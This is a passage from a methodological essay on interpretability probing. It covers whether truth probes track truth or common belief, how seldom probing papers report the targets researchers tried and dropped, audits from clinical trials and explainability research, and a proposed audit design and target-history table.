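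A probe's performance also depends on the difficulty of the statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about lists of cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present in a form that the first probe couldn't detect. The longer statements also contain more words, so length may explain part of the failure. Even for simple facts, adding the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement produced truth directions almost at right angles to those found without it.

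### True or commonly believed

All these tests leave open the possibility that the probes detect whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, largely because they didn't address it. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements, and say that they therefore can't distinguish truth from common belief. Bürger and colleagues built most of their data from the same kinds of statement. Negating a statement doesn't separate the two, because people who believe that Paris is in France also believe that it isn't in Australia.

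*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It uses "era-believed" statements, which are plausible falsehoods that people accepted in an earlier period. A probe that separated these from "era-false" statements pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This suggests that the model represents what an era believed separately from what is true. But belief in a past era isn't the same as common belief today, and the angle between two probes can be misleading. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary measure of similarity between probe directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a measure that gave less weight to directions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%. The role-playing paper also notes that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

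A direct test would vary truth and common belief independently, using accepted truths, misconceptions, surprising truths and falsehoods that nobody believes. A researcher would train the truth probe on ordinary statements, freeze it, and then score it against both labels on the misconceptions and surprising truths, where the labels disagree. A score near chance for both would suggest that the probe follows neither label. The researcher would also need to ask the model about each statement, because a model that has learned a misconception may represent it as true. In that case, the probe would disagree with the truth label even though it correctly reflects what the model represents.

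Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend also to be verifiable, widely accepted and printed in textbooks. Labeling mistakes can even favour the wrong target. The scientific facts data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which isn't clearly true. If researchers label such statements as true, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

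## How often papers report the targets they tried

Nobody appears to have counted how often probing papers report the targets that researchers tried and dropped, though there are audits of related habits in interpretability research and of similar omissions in other fields.

Published papers alone can't show what share of teams that change a probe's target report doing so, because the total number of teams that changed targets is unknown. Suppose someone reads 200 probing papers, each by a different team, and finds 12 that mention a dropped target. If only 15 of the 200 teams changed targets, 80% of those teams reported it. If 120 teams did, only 10% reported it.

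Current guidelines give researchers little reason to report the targets they tried. Barez and colleagues' six standards for probing studies include control tasks, simple probes and checks across random seeds and data splits, but not a list of the targets tried. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting negative cases to guard against cherry-picking, but its only advice specific to probing is to follow it with causal interventions. It adds that the field has no standard process for recording such practices and comparing them across studies. A team could follow nearly all of both sets of recommendations without mentioning that its first target failed.

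### The nearest audits

In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. A researcher who ablates a probe's direction, for example, assumes that this removes the whole concept from the network. Lin and Liu chose ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and two of them were on probing. None of the ten had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and the other four did not discuss them.

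Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which don't show whether the main text has one, so the 30 papers are weaker evidence than the ten. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders didn't read full texts but still call the absence of these sections a robust finding.

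The coders also agreed poorly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. When another coder went through the 30 papers, kappa between the new answers and the ones already settled on was 0.08.

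Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement between coders strengthens their case, because they would easily recognise clearly stated assumptions. Lin and Liu may be partly right, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement. In any case, a paper could state every causal assumption and still leave out nine failed targets.

For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model being explained, and 11% claimed to include a user study. None of the questions was about discarded targets or analyses.

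Adding such a question would not be enough, because the model's answers can be wrong. The researchers checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 97%. Errors at this rate matter most when a practice is rare. If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would flag 12% of papers as listing dropped targets even if none did.

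In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had terms suggesting tests with people, such as "user evaluation". The team read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237 (54%), or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

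The 0.7% is a minimum, because the search missed any study that a paper described only in its main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but two other surveys produced higher figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11%, and in a review that Suh and colleagues cite, one in five of 300 papers tested with users. Those surveys covered leading conferences instead of the whole database, which may explain part of the gap. A similar search for dropped targets would probably miss even more, because abstracts have little room for failed attempts and researchers have no standard term for them.

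### Fields where auditors can check the plan

Clinical trials are easier to audit because researchers must register a trial's outcomes before it starts. An outcome is a measure used to judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. They compared each report with the trial's protocol or, if they couldn't find one, its registry entry.

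| | Planned | Reported as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 74 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 (55%) |

The researchers also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. They declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added. In all, 58 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy.

That 87% includes discrepancies in minor outcomes. The nearest equivalent to dropping a probe's main target is leaving out a planned primary outcome, which happened in 13 trials (19%). Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct reporting if the researchers declared it, whatever the reason, so their figures measure undeclared changes, as an audit of probing should. Goldacre and colleagues also added two outcomes that were not in their own protocol, and declared them.

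Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits similarly compared the original questionnaires from survey experiments with the published papers to identify conditions and outcomes that the papers left out.

Registered trials are an imperfect comparison for probing. Registration commits researchers to certain outcomes, so an undeclared change breaks a commitment. Most probing researchers make no such commitment, and trying several targets is a normal part of exploring a network. Trial outcomes also take months of work with patients to collect, whereas a researcher can retrain a probe in minutes, so many more attempts could go unreported. However, many probing studies use standard datasets with fixed labels, which may make relabeling less common. No one knows which of these differences matters more, so neither the 87% nor the 19% is a reasonable guess for probing.

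But the trials show that a reporting rule achieves little by itself. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require researchers to declare changed outcomes. When Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, the journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Probing researchers have no such rule, so they probably don't report their dropped targets much more reliably.

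A few probing studies have registered plans, and an auditor could check those in the same way. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that preregistration lets others assess how much HARKing took place, whether or not it was intentional.

### What the Othello paper disclosed

For the Othello relabeling, readers can compare the conference paper with the posts in which Nanda describes how he did the work.

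| | Conference paper | Nanda's posts |
|---|---|---|
| The old target and its score | Black, white or empty, with a score for each layer | The same target, as the result he doubted |
| Where the new target came from | A "key insight" | The behaviour of a few neurons |
| Targets tried in between | None mentioned | Black and white, with separate probes for odd and even moves |
| Data that shaped the choice | Not stated | A small batch of games, on which he looked at the neurons' strongest responses |
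| Credit | Nanda, for discovering the relative representation | Also Chris Olah, for the wording "mine" and "yours" |

Nanda and colleagues disclosed the relabeling. They named the earlier target, scored both targets on the same activations, and did not claim to have expected "mine" and "yours" from the start. But an auditor with only the paper would record one change of target and miss the separate probes for odd and even moves.

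Nanda and colleagues also could hardly have left out the failed target, because another team had already published it. When a team's own first target fails before anyone has published it, nobody outside the team will notice if the paper omits it. The Othello paper is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers usually report their failed targets.

Even Nanda's posts are incomplete. He wrote them from his research notes, calls the story "somewhat stylised", and published them because he wished more researchers would show how they work. Lan and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about published work is scattered across blog posts, forum threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which may be deleted.

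### Why published text gives only a lower bound

*Time to adjust* (2020), a paper on replication in experimental psychology, distinguishes selection that is evident in a published paper from selection that is not. An auditor who reads only the papers can't count hidden selection, so the number of relabelings reported in them is a lower bound on the true number.

Finding none at all would also prove less than it seems. Suppose an auditor draws 60 probing papers at random and finds no relabeling. If a share p of all such papers involved one, and the auditor could always detect it, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

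p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

So finding none in 60 papers is still compatible with a rate as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require finding none in about 300 papers.

The auditor won't detect every relabeling, though. If the auditor can detect only a share s of them from the text, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − s·p)⁶⁰, and the upper limit on p rises to 0.049/s.

| Share of relabelings that the text reveals | Highest rate compatible with finding none in 60 papers |
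|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| One in five | 24% |
| One in 20 | 97% |

Nobody knows which row applies to probing. If it is the last, reading 60 papers and finding nothing would rule out almost nothing.

### An audit that could answer the question

An auditor would first list every paper, including preprints, from a chosen period that trains a probe on a network's activations, then draw a random sample from each year and venue. A deliberately chosen sample like Lin and Liu's can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The auditor would also need to read full texts and appendices, where a dropped target is most likely to be mentioned.

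They would answer each question below with "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

| Question | Rule for coders |
|---|---|
| Does the paper mention a target that the researchers tried and replaced? | Count changes to labels, classes, thresholds and exclusions. Don't count a comparison that they planned from the start. |
| Was it the researchers' own target? | Count replacements of another team's target separately, as in Othello. |
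| Does the paper give the old target's score? | The score must come from the same data and type of probe as the new one. |
| Does it explain what prompted the change? | "Accuracy was low" counts. "These labels are more natural" doesn't. |
| Does it state which data the researchers had seen by then? | They must name the dataset or split. |
| Does it state how many targets they tried? | "We explored several" doesn't count. |

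For each "yes", the coder should copy out the sentence that supports it, because coders agree more readily about visible facts than about judgements. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) found this in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, an audit of 121 papers from a major machine-learning conference. Two of the three reviewers read each paper, and the third settled disagreements. Kappa for the three pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 on whether a paper reported confidence intervals, and from 0.32 to 0.67 on whether it compared its method with one accepted as the best. The reviewers dropped two further papers because they couldn't agree about this comparison even after a third reading.

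Practice before the main coding should help coders apply the definitions consistently. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), all the auditors first read the same paper, discussed where they disagreed and refined their definitions. They then divided up the remaining papers so that two people read each one.

The auditor could compare successive preprint versions to find relabelings that the final text omits, checking for changed label definitions and missing results. Kirin's study of human preference, for example, openly corrects an earlier version. But many teams will post their first preprint only after they have settled on a target, so comparing versions won't reveal most of the targets they tried.

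Code histories go back further when they exist. A renamed labelling function or a deleted script can reveal a target that never reached the paper. Nanda's exploratory code, for example, is in the Othello paper's public repository. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of a language model's internal features, released its plan, the plan's one revision and its measurements with a full version history. Such releases may be rare. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) found a working link to code or trained models in only eight of 101 papers on recognising emotions from recorded signals. Even a public repository may hold only the finished code, uploaded all at once.

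The auditor should therefore also survey the researchers anonymously, soon after publication, about how many targets they scored for a particular paper. Bell and Kampman suggest a similar survey for machine learning, modelled on one of more than 2,000 psychologists. They report that 67% of those psychologists admitted to selective reporting. Some interpretability users will also admit to weak practice. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 8 of 34 researchers and practitioners said that they had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. However, researchers who relabelled often may be less willing to reply, and others will have forgotten some attempts.

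Comparing papers' text with their code histories can show how many relabelings each source misses. Suppose that, among papers with full code histories, a reviewer finds 12 relabelings in the text and 20 in the code, with 6 appearing in both. The text then includes 6 of the 20 found in the code, or 30%. If it includes the same share of all relabelings, the true total is about 12/0.30 = 40, although the reviewer found only 26. The true total is probably higher, because researchers who describe their failed targets in print are probably also more likely to leave them in their code. The 30% is also an estimate of s in the calculation above, but it is probably too high for the same reason.

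Goldacre and colleagues had a plan to compare each trial with, and spent one to seven hours per trial. At that pace, checking 60 probing papers would take 60 to 420 hours, not counting any survey.

### A target history for papers to print

Researchers could make much of this investigation unnecessary by including a short history of the targets they tried. Incentives may help. Bell and Kampman cite a journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39% after it began awarding badges for open practices.

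The example below continues the invented restaurant study, in which the researcher tried four targets on an exploration set of 1,000 reviews before registering the last one. Each exploration score is the best of 24 layers. Before opening the confirmation set, she fixed the layer for each target she would test again. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

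| Target | Why she tried it | Data she had seen | Exploration score | Confirmation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four or five stars against the rest | First choice, using the site's own ratings | Training reviews only | 66% (60%) | 65% (60%) |
| 2. The same, without three-star reviews | Many of target 1's mistakes were three-star reviews | Target 1's mistakes on the exploration set | 76% (75%) | Not tested |
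| 3. Three stars or more against the rest | Target 2 barely beat the commonest answer | The same, and target 2's score | 81% (80%) | Not tested |
| 4. Above or below the reviewer's own average | Some four-star reviews from generous reviewers read like complaints | The same, and target 3's score | 74% (52%) | 71% (52%) |
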